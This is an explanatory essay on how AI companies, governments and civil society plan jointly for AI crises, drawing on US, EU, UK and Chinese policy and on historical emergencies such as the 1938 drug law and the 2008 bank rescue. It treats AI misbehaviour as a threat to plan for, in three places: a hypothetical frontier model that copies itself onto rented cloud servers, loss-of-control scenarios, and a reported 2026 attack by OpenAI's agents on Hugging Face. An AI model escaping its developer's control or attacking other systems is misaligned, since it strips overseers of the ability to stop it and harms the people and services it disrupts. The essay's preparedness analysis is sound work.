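# How AI companies, governments and civil society plan together for AI crises

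## What joint preparedness planning is and who has to take part

Preparedness planning means deciding before an emergency who will detect it, make decisions, act, pay and inform the public. Fire services, hospitals and central banks have done this for generations, but the practice is new in artificial intelligence. There it needs at least three kinds of participant: the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers), public bodies with legal authority, and civil society. Civil society means organisations that are neither state nor business, such as research institutes, campaign groups, professional bodies and independent evaluators.

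Much of the vocabulary of preparedness planning comes from disaster management. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) describes contingency planning as a process that "establishes arrangements in advance to enable timely, effective and appropriate responses". The process should produce a plan for coordinated action that gives specific institutions their own roles, resources and lines of communication, and they should update and exercise the plan regularly. A list of risks or a statement of principles does not meet that description.

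### What would count as an AI crisis

An AI crisis is an event in which AI causes or threatens harm too large or too fast for ordinary procedures to handle. If a chatbot gives someone bad advice, no emergency plan is needed, because that person can complain or sue and the company can withdraw the product.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes three routes to a crisis. The first is deliberate misuse. A small group might use AI to help engineer a pathogen, or plotters might combine automated propaganda, faked recordings of national leaders and cyberattacks to bring down a government. The second is malfunction, where nobody intends harm but an autonomous weapon misidentifies its target, or an AI system that controls a power grid fails and takes neighbouring systems down with it.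 The third is systemic failure, which arises because so much of society depends on a few suppliers. If the major AI providers all failed at once, the banks, hospitals and food distributors that rely on them could fail too.

The routes overlap. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. It may begin as a malfunction and become systemic if the system already runs something important. One crisis can also set off another, as when a cyberattack causes a market panic. Responders may not know in the first hours which kind of crisis they are facing, so a plan is weak if it works only when they have diagnosed the crisis correctly.

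How much harm counts as a catastrophe is a matter of choice. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the bill's text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) set a similar threshold for an AI catastrophe of at least dozens of casualties or billions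 of dollars' worth of damage, which they consider consistent with the most severe tier in China's national plan for natural disaster relief.

People can check such a figure afterwards, but it is a poor guide to when a crisis starts, because a crisis can be well under way before anyone is hurt. California's definition would also exclude a simultaneous outage at several AI providers, which could do enormous economic damage, because no model would have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control.

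### Prevention, preparedness, response and recovery

Emergency managers divide their work into phases. TechTarget, a trade publisher, traces the scheme to a 1979 US National Governors Association guide that listed mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency still teaches those four in *Mitigation and the Emergency Management Cycle*. China's Emergency Response Law also has four phases, but it combines prevention with preparedness and treats monitoring and early warning as a separate phase. The UN's definitions of prevention, preparedness, response and recovery are the easiest to apply to AI.

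In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They argue that nobody has to estimate how likely this is before asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers would stop it.

Prevention means trying to avoid the event. The developer tests whether the model can copy itself, secures the files that contain it, limits its access to outside computers, and holds the model back if the tests go badly. A regulator may require the tests.

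Preparedness planning assumes that prevention can fail. Before a crisis, the developer, a government agency and the large cloud companies agree on who will call whom, at any hour, and what evidence the developer will hand over. They find out which law, if any, lets an official order a cloud company to shut down a customer's machines, and who compensates customers if the order shuts down the wrong machines. Then they rehearse the plan and fix the problems they find, such as an outdated contact list. FEMA similarly describes preparedness as a continuous cycle of planning, training, exercising, evaluating and taking corrective action.

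The response to an AI crisis begins when someone notices a problem, such as an engineer reading the developer's logs or a cloud company that cannot reach the owner of a very busy account. The developer confirms that the model is its own, the cloud companies isolate the machines, the agency uses its powers and warns other possible victims, and an official tells the public what is and isn't known.

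Recovery takes longer. It involves restoring the services that the shutdown interrupted, paying for the damage, and finding out how the model escaped. The UN definition covers improving things as well as restoring them, so recovery also includes changing the tests and the law. These changes also count as prevention for the next event, which is one reason emergency managers draw the phases as a circle.

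Writers on AI do not all use these terms the same way. Zhang and colleagues use "emergency preparedness" to mean measures that make a catastrophe less likely, and say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. Under the UN's definitions, building codes are prevention, while fire escapes and drills are closer to preparedness. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can have a thorough policy on dangerous capabilities and still not know which official to call in a crisis.

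Some early evidence suggests that this neglected middle phase determines how much of a response is possible. In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues judged whether a government could use particular capabilities within the time that various AI scenarios would allow. In the vast majority of cases, they concluded that it could do so only if it had prepared beforehand. The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and the research team did the rating and treats the results as tentative. Still, the answer is probably similar for powers that no agency has ever used.

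### Why no group can plan alone

In the case of the model that copies itself, the developer has the model, the logs of what it did and the staff who understand it. It can switch off every copy on its own servers, but only the cloud company can switch off copies on rented machines. The developer also has no right to enter another firm's data centre, and no ambulances to send if the model has disrupted a hospital.

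California's SB 53 covers only about five to eight AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A handful of private companies therefore hold most of the knowledge about how frontier systems behave and fail, and Wilkinson and colleagues point out that governments cannot coordinate a response to a threat they cannot see. Regulators mostly lack the computing power, specialists and legal authority to examine proprietary models themselves. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which is less than the major laboratories spend in a week, according to Chatham House.

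Governments have powers and services that companies lack. A public authority can compel a third party to act, open a criminal investigation or order an evacuation. Its intelligence services may know whether a foreign state is behind an attack, and its emergency services look after the injured. But general legal authority does not guarantee that a government can make a cloud company, for example, act on a Sunday night. As late as August 2026, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, said that no US federal plan governed what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. That statement came before the federal measures of that autumn.

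Infrastructure operators also need to take part because they bear much of the damage. A hospital or an electricity company knows which of its functions depend on AI and how long it can manage without them, which neither the developer nor the ministry is likely to know. Some operators can also change the outcome. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses a method from safety engineering to examine how controls over AI systems can fail. It suggests that such an analysis include company leadership, regulators, incident-reporting hubs, computing providers and network operators as well as the developer's own engineers, since all of them may be able to affect what happens.

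The case for including civil society is less obvious, because it controls neither the AI models nor the police. That case rests partly on conflicts of interest among companies and governments. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold what their systems can do and security reasons not to disclose weaknesses. A government trying to attract AI investment may accept reassurances too readily. Independent evaluators can check both the developers and the government if someone gives them access.

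Civil society groups also write and test policy. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. The Future Society works with federal officials, Congressional staff and state agencies to test how well existing AI laws would work in a national security crisis.

Crisis response also depends on public trust, which nobody can build at short notice. Wilkinson and colleagues recount that low trust and false information led people to resist emergency measures during the COVID-19 pandemic. In an AI crisis, the first warning may come from a company with a product to protect or a minister who recently praised that product, and confirmation from an outside body could decide whether people act on it. Disaster management already includes such bodies. The UN General Assembly report describes national platforms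 for reducing disaster risk in which public, private and civil-society members all take part.

Each additional participant makes leaks more likely and slows decisions, and a plan that lists the weak points of a power grid should not circulate freely. Participants also want different things. A developer may want protection from liability in return for being candid, while a campaign group may want publication. A joint plan has to set out who can see what, or the parties will argue about it during the emergency.

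### Five ways of planning together

Information sharing is the simplest mechanism. Developers, agencies and infrastructure operators keep a channel open for warnings and technical details, and agree beforehand who may use the information.

In joint exercises, the people who would respond to a crisis practise on an invented one. The most common form is the tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through the crisis step by step. Developers could supply material for it from their own hazard analyses.

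Reporting duties require a developer to tell a public body when an AI system has caused or nearly caused certain kinds of harm. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

Early access lets a public institute or an outside evaluator test a model before its release, so officials learn of a dangerous ability in time to prepare for it.

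Plans drafted in advance range from playbooks to the full text of a law or treaty. A playbook is a written procedure for who contacts whom, with what information and in what order.

One mechanism cannot replace another. The Future Society observes that "reporting is not response". A prompt report helps little if the office that receives it has no power to act and does not know whom to contact next. An exercise can reveal that an agency lacks a legal power, but only a legislature can grant that power.

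Legislatures seldom grant such powers before the public can see the danger. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. Such an event can open a policy window, a short period in which a law that was politically impossible can pass. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that the window closes quickly, as attention moves on, vested interests regroup or another crisis takes over.

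The political response to a crisis depends as much on its visibility as on its danger. Legislators who had refused for years to let an agency order cloud shutdowns might agree within weeks if the runaway model disabled a payment network for two days. If engineers quietly recovered the model overnight, probably nothing would change, although the underlying failure would be the same.

A shelf-ready, or "off-the-shelf", plan is a law, treaty, order or procedure drafted in advance so that a government can adopt it quickly in a crisis. Some plans include a trigger condition, a fact agreed in advance that puts the plan or an emergency power into effect. Without a draft, legislators must write one in a hurry or miss the chance to act. But a badly made or oppressive draft can be adopted just as quickly, so it matters who writes a draft and who has the chance to object while there is still time to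 change it.

Four questions help distinguish a working plan from one that exists only on paper. The first is whether the people who hold the logs, have the legal powers and run the vulnerable systems all took part. The second is what they decided beforehand, down to names, deadlines and money. The third is whether they were bound by a law, a contract or only a promise that any of them could drop. The fourth is whether anyone used the plan when the emergency came.

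## Why governments rarely regulate before a visible disaster

Experts described most of the dangers in the previous section well before any government gave an agency the power to respond to them. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the weakness of international AI governance on political economy rather than a lack of foresight. Much the same is true inside countries. Political scientists had studied similar delays in government action on floods, oil spills and nuclear power long before anyone studied them in AI.

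### Voters reward relief more than preparation

A politician who prevents a disaster has little to show voters. They cannot see the flood damage that a levee prevented, and the flood may not come until the politician has left office. Disaster relief is more visible because it often reaches voters as a payment from a government they can identify.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters behave accordingly. They combined county records of five presidential elections (1988 to 2004) with federal disaster spending and the damage that natural disasters caused. Relief included compensation for lost crops and grants to families, while preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each county and election:

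incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + error

Each spending term is the natural logarithm of one plus the dollars spent per person over the three years before the election. The county effect controls for lasting differences between counties, such as hurricane exposure, and the year effect controls for national conditions. β₂ and β₃ therefore show whether the president's party did unusually well where spending had risen unusually fast.

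Relief spending was associated with more votes for the incumbent party. In the fuller version of the model, β₂ was 0.454, so an increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share. Healy and Malhotra estimated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient for preparedness was −0.136, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Federal spending also favored relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

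That was poor value. A 1 per cent rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105 per cent fall in damage during the next cycle, about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 within one cycle. Counting later cycles, with 4 per cent interest and projects that lose 6 per cent of their value a year, Healy and Malhotra estimated a total saving of about $15 per dollar. The standard error implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the one-cycle saving. The estimate is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund, so the next project might return less.

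Voters may simply have been rewarding the money they received. When Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from collective relief, such as clearing debris, they found that only the payments won votes.

The main challenge comes from Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024). *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* argues that election results cannot show what people want if people never hear what the government spent on prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent said the government should prioritise prevention and 20 per cent said relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Support fell only modestly after respondents considered the case for relief. The sample was not random, and respondents who had just read a definition of prevention knew more than most voters do on election day. But the paper also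 found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures, and that result is harder to attribute to people giving the answer they think is expected.

Voters may reward preparedness less than relief partly because they doubt that preparedness works. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked people in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, to choose between invented candidates whose efforts and results varied at random. Respondents rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness. But when they learned that the preparedness had reduced the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief.

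These results are more compatible than the titles suggest. People can want preparation and still give politicians no credit for it, because they don't notice it or don't expect it to work. AI makes both problems worse, since there has been no series of AI catastrophes to learn from and parts of any serious plan have to stay confidential. But it would be a mistake to blame public indifference. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours who campaigns for much stricter rules, cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

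### How a problem reaches the agenda

A popular measure still has to compete for legislators' time. The political scientist John Kingdon studied that competition by interviewing people who worked on US federal health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent streams.

The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as problems because of a statistic, a crisis or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals, often for years, and those that last tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on them. The politics stream includes the national mood, the balance of interest groups and election results. A policy window opens when a change in the problem or politics stream makes action possible. Someone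 must then connect a problem to a proposal while politicians are willing to listen.

Kingdon's account explains why good evidence and a finished bill can sit unused for a decade. It is less helpful in predicting when a window will open, and almost any law can be described as a meeting of three streams after it has passed. AI campaigners have still drawn a practical lesson from it. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blogger writing as gabsherm argues, as a hypothesis to test, that advocates need short, credible drafts and established relationships with legislative staff before a crisis.

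In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, the events that open policy windows. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster's size did not determine what followed. Much depended on whether an organised group was ready to use the event. Seismologists and engineers pressed for better policy after each earthquake, but hurricanes had no comparable lobby for much of the period he studied.

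Many AI harms would not meet Birkland's definition. A model that slightly worsens thousands of medical decisions harms people gradually and in different places, and a company may learn of a dangerous failure months before the public does. The events of summer 2026 came closer to meeting the definition. Wiblin thinks two of them did the most to build support in Congress. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. But he says they did not produce a large enough majority for the rules he wants.

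### Acting before the evidence is in

Legislators who do pay attention face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a scientific review backed by more than 30 governments, calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so officials may have to decide before much evidence exists. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if officials wait for proof, the harm may occur before any protection is in place, and some protections may no longer be possible.

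David Collingridge described an earlier version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem and did not foresee traffic deaths or the redesign of cities.

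In Collingridge's dilemma, regulators lose the chance to act as dependence on a technology builds up over decades. The AI report adds that a jump in capability could outpace regulators even where few people yet depend on the system. Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives open. The AI report points to early-warning systems, and to frameworks in which new evidence of a risk triggers particular safeguards.

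Policy also causes some of the uncertainty about AI. Developers hold most of the test results, so a legislature that waits for evidence without requiring disclosure may wait a long time. When there is little evidence, a duty to report test results or incidents is easier to justify than a limit on training, because reporting is meant to produce the missing evidence.

### Who bears the cost of a rule

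AI regulation would benefit almost everyone a little, but its costs would fall on a few companies. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise more readily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A company that stands to lose a billion dollars will pay for lobbyists, while a citizen whose risk would fall slightly has no reason to spend a week on the same bill. Future victims of an accident cannot organise at all, since nobody knows who they are.

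The available figures fit that account. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50 per cent in four years, to $175 million in 2025, though this covers many subjects besides AI. For the United States in 2026, gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending, but gives no source. The lobbyist count is at best a rough indication, since such counts can include people who list AI as one issue among many.

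Lobbying spending does not prove influence, and governments sometimes push for the weaker rules that industry wants. During negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker requirements on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. They said they were concerned about competitiveness, which gave them their own reason to seek weaker rules, regardless of what their national companies had told them.

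Developers do not always oppose rules. According to Wiblin, the leading companies are now begging for more time to test their systems. A rule that binds every competitor can give a company that time without the market share it would lose by slowing down alone. This gives legislators a chance to win companies' support, although a company may favour regulation in general and still fight the clause that would hurt its business most.

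### Public budgets and private investment

A government that overcomes these pressures still needs people who can write and enforce the rules. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the companies running the largest data centres will make $527 billion of capital investments worldwide in 2026. The EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its entire AI Act, so one year of the industry's spending would be more than 400 times as much. The gap has since widened. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the planned spending of just those four companies at $725 billion, following their first-quarter results.

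These ratios exaggerate the difficulty. Most of the private money buys chips, buildings and electricity, and an AI regulator does not have to match that spending. It needs only enough money to test the models itself. Many governments lack even that, and Wilkinson and colleagues find that agencies largely depend on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

Weak capacity then becomes a reason to postpone regulation. Legislators hesitate to give an agency duties it cannot perform, and finance ministries hesitate to fund it until it has duties. A crisis can end this deadlock by releasing money, but the agency still needs time to train inspectors.

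### The race with China

American opponents of regulation often argue that safety rules would surrender the country's lead in AI to China, because they would slow American companies without binding Chinese ones. That lead, they argue, may bring a lasting military and economic advantage. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how the American and Chinese governments both treat AI as essential to their position in the world. Neither will readily accept an enforceable treaty, because the American government sees no reason to restrain its companies through an international agreement, and the Chinese government cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the files that contain a trained system.

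The argument has force against a strict limit on training that only one side observes, but it is much weaker against regulation in general. Wiblin argues that some rules protect a lead. He considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, and proposes that Congress make the companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. China also has binding rules for its own AI services, so it is inaccurate to describe it as an unregulated rival. A lead is also worth little to a government if its own developers lose control of the system.

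Preparedness planning mostly avoids the objection that regulation slows AI developers and lets rivals get ahead. An emergency contact list or a legal power to isolate a data centre barely slows a developer until someone uses it. Rivalry can still delay such measures when politicians assume that every AI bill will slow development.

### Washington, Brussels and London

The US federal government has tried to remove AI rules as well as declining to make them. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it used federal broadband funding to pressure states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. It also called for a federal law to override state rules, which lawyers call preemption.

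The administration relied heavily on the rivalry argument here, presenting a patchwork of 50 state regimes as a handicap in the contest with China. There is a reasonable case for a single national standard, since a model released in one state is available in all of them. But overriding state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement would leave a gap in regulation. A president also cannot repeal a state statute. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. After the November 2026 election, Wiblin was still looking to California for stopgap rules.

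The European Union did legislate early, with the AI Act, but later postponed part of it. The Act's "high-risk" duties cover uses such as recruitment, credit and education, as well as AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for those uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute Europe's wider retreat to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards setting out how to comply were late, and enforcing duties that nobody could interpret would have achieved little. Lobbying and weak capacity are hard to separate here, because each made the other a more persuasive reason for delay.

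Britain does not yet have binding rules for frontier AI to postpone. Before it won the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised such rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In office it gave priority to American investment and a business environment closer to that of the United States, as Wilkinson and colleagues recount. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. Britain has one of the best-known public bodies for testing AI, so a lack of expertise cannot fully explain the delay.

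### The votes in the new Congress

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 changed Kingdon's politics stream without any new disaster. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives (ABC News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026) and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026). The 56 include two senators who caucus with the Democrats (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). Three House races were still open on 2 December, one because of a recount in Minnesota and two because of run-offs in Louisiana (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

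An ordinary bill needs 218 votes to pass a full House, and the Democrats have at least 41 more than that. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate, known as a filibuster, and it takes 60 votes to stop them. If the president vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber support it again.

| Step | Votes needed with everyone voting | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
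|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |

These numbers assume that every Democrat votes in favour, and each Democrat who defects adds one to the last column. Winning over four Republican senators is achievable. Wiblin names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among the Republicans who have led on the issue. Winning over eleven would require a quarter of all Senate Republicans to vote against a president of their own party. In the House, roughly one Republican in six would need to vote in favour.

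According to AP's *Democrats have won the US Senate*, Trump promised during the campaign to veto the Democrats' agenda. A strong standalone AI bill therefore looks unlikely unless he changes his mind or Republicans break with him in large numbers. The election result does not clearly show that voters want them to do so. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth strongest cause of the swing, while AP emphasises prices, the war in Iran and concern about corruption.

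More modest measures are more likely to pass. Wiblin expects broad support for protecting model weights and tightening export controls, and sees some signs of support for whistleblower protection, incident reporting to Congress and emergency shutdown mechanisms. Congress could also attach funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to a bill that must pass to keep the government running. A president can still veto such a bill, as Trump did with the annual defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him. Committees can also hold hearings without the president's signature and question company staff under oath.

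Wiblin guesses that it will take another event at least as shocking as those of 2026 to get a supermajority for rules that would slow development. Wiblin is an advocate, but the arithmetic makes the guess plausible.

### When waiting is reasonable

Some people who oppose early regulation have considered the risks and still prefer to wait. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no specific regime for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and legislators had to add one during the negotiations. If the first version had passed quickly, Europe would have had a detailed law that largely missed the systems now causing most concern. Once a rule exists, companies build compliance departments around it and officials defend it, so correcting it can take years.

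Early rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. A safety assessment costs much the same whether a developer has 50 employees or 50,000, and large firms can send experts to help write the requirements. If regulators adopt the leading companies' current methods as the standard, a newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar design may struggle to get approval. Legislators can reduce this risk by exempting smaller developers, as California did with a law that covers only a handful of companies. Exemptions are also risky, because a small company may one day train a dangerous model.

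Waiting makes the most sense when mistakes can be reversed and time will bring better information. Rules for a chatbot's tone of voice can wait for evidence, since users can complain and the company can change the product. The case for waiting is much weaker for a system that might help someone make a pathogen, because the first clear proof of danger could be an epidemic.

Delaying regulation also does not guarantee better law. Wiblin expects that after a severe incident the typical legislator debating it will know less about AI than today's specialists, and that an angry public may welcome rules because they hurt the companies. People who fear clumsy regulation therefore have reason to worry about a bill written in the week after an incident. A legislature can postpone limits on training until it knows more, but decide now which agency takes emergency calls and what that agency may order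 a company to do.

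## Prepared plans in earlier crises, from 1938 to COVID-19

Advocates of preparing plans before a crisis believe that this work shapes the response and the laws that follow. Five episodes between 1937 and 2020 allow a rough check of that belief, because in each one someone had prepared a bill, a list of powers, a memo, an agency or an exercise before the emergency.

### The drug bill and the elixir deaths

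In 1933 the United States still regulated medicines under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. The government could seize adulterated or mislabelled products but could not review them before they went on sale. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its parent, the Department of Agriculture, drafted a replacement that year, and Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced it. It became known as the Tugwell Bill, after Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture. To win support, officials exhibited dangerous products that were legal under the 1906 act. According to the FDA's own history, a reporter called the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors".

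The bill then spent five years in Congress, where makers of patent medicines fought it. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the two sides had resolved most of their arguments by 1937, but the bill was still stalled.

That autumn a Tennessee company began selling sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, in a liquid form that it hoped would appeal to children. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical similar to antifreeze. It had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died. The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the product, and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons distributed. It could act only because the company had labeled the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

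Public anger pushed the bill through Congress, but it also changed the old draft's sections on drugs, as the FDA describes. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938. It required manufacturers to submit an application showing that a new drug was safe before they could sell it, according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*, a short history by the American body that sets quality standards for medicines. The draft helped mainly because legislators had already argued through most of its other clauses and could concentrate on this requirement, though they still took about eight months.

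*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how the new requirement changed the FDA from an agency that mostly confiscated bad products into one that evaluated new ones. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety data, and the FDA never approved the application. The 1938 act did not require proof that a drug worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962, after the thalidomide scandal.

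### Surveillance powers after 11 September

Congress moved much faster in 2001. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The House of Representatives had passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1.

The Justice Department could draft the Patriot Act quickly because it had wanted many of the powers for years. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for wider wiretapping powers, but Congress left most of them out of the counter-terrorism law it passed in 1996. In 2000 the administration proposed that the rules for recording which numbers a suspect dials should also cover internet traffic. The 2001 act made that change. It also allowed roving wiretaps in intelligence investigations, which follow a suspect from one phone to another.

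Congress had much less time to consider the safeguards. The House Judiciary Committee negotiated a compromise and approved it unanimously, but shortly before the vote the House leadership replaced it with a text closer to the Senate's. Many members had little chance to read the new text before voting on it.

Sceptical legislators won a sunset clause, under which a power lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. After hearings, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two. One of these, Section 215, let investigators obtain business records through a secret court. The government used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and the public found out only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. Congress ended the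 bulk collection in 2015, and Section 215 lapsed in March 2020.

The sunset clause therefore worked slowly and only in part. It required Congress to vote again, but the 2006 debate took place before the public knew how the government would use the power. An emergency power over AI companies would need both an expiry date and mandatory public reports on its use.

### The Treasury's plan to break the glass

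The US Treasury began preparing for a financial crisis two years before the worst of it. When Henry Paulson became Treasury secretary in summer 2006, he told his staff to expect a shock to the financial system. They considered terrorist attacks, blackouts, hedge fund losses and the failure of a major bank, but did not think any of these was imminent.

After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, two advisers to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote the "Break the Glass" Bank Recapitalization Plan. Swagel writes in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that the memo went through more than a dozen versions in discussions within the Treasury and with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. That April, Paulson took both men to see Fed chairman Ben Bernanke, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

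The memo addressed a shortage of bank capital, the cushion of shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Banks held mortgage assets that were losing value, and each loss made the cushion thinner. Swagel and Kashkari set out four ways to respond:

- buy the troubled assets from the banks
- insure the assets against further losses
- buy shares in the banks, which would add capital directly
- refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee, so that fewer borrowers defaulted

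They envisaged a fund of $500 billion, when one estimate put the likely mortgage losses of US institutions at $250 billion.

All four options needed Congress to act, and the Treasury did not ask it to. The economy was still growing, and Swagel thought it unimaginable that legislators would provide that much money. Paulson and Bernanke would have to tell Congress that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), written by three other officials who worked on the rescue, describes a further worry that if the Treasury asked for emergency powers and Congress refused, the refusal might start the panic.

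The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Three days later, Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal with a clause that barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. The clause provoked a fierce reaction, and legislators added several layers of oversight. Swagel later called the sparseness of the text a communications mistake. The Treasury had worked on policy options for six months but still had no bill that answered the questions legislators were certain to ask.

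On 29 September the House rejected the rescue by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 8.8 per cent that day, which wiped out more than $1 trillion in market value. The Senate passed an amended version, and the House approved it on 3 October by 263 to 171.

Paulson had wanted to buy assets, but the Treasury soon abandoned that option. Jester and colleagues explain that there were more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities to price, and that advisers did not expect even small test auctions before December. Buying bank shares would also support more lending, because each dollar of new capital could support between $8 and $12 of it, while a dollar spent on assets bought only a dollar's worth. At that ratio, the $250 billion that the Treasury set aside for banks could support $2 trillion to $3 trillion of lending.

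The Treasury could switch without returning to Congress because the act covered more than mortgages. It also let the secretary buy "any other financial instrument" if he judged, after consulting the Fed chairman, that the purchase was necessary for financial stability. Officials still had to design the investments, because their earlier work had assumed that private investors would match the government's money, and by October few would. They wrote new terms in four days, from 9 to 13 October, and presented them to the heads of the nine largest banks. The Treasury eventually put capital into nearly 700 lenders, according to Brookings (2018).

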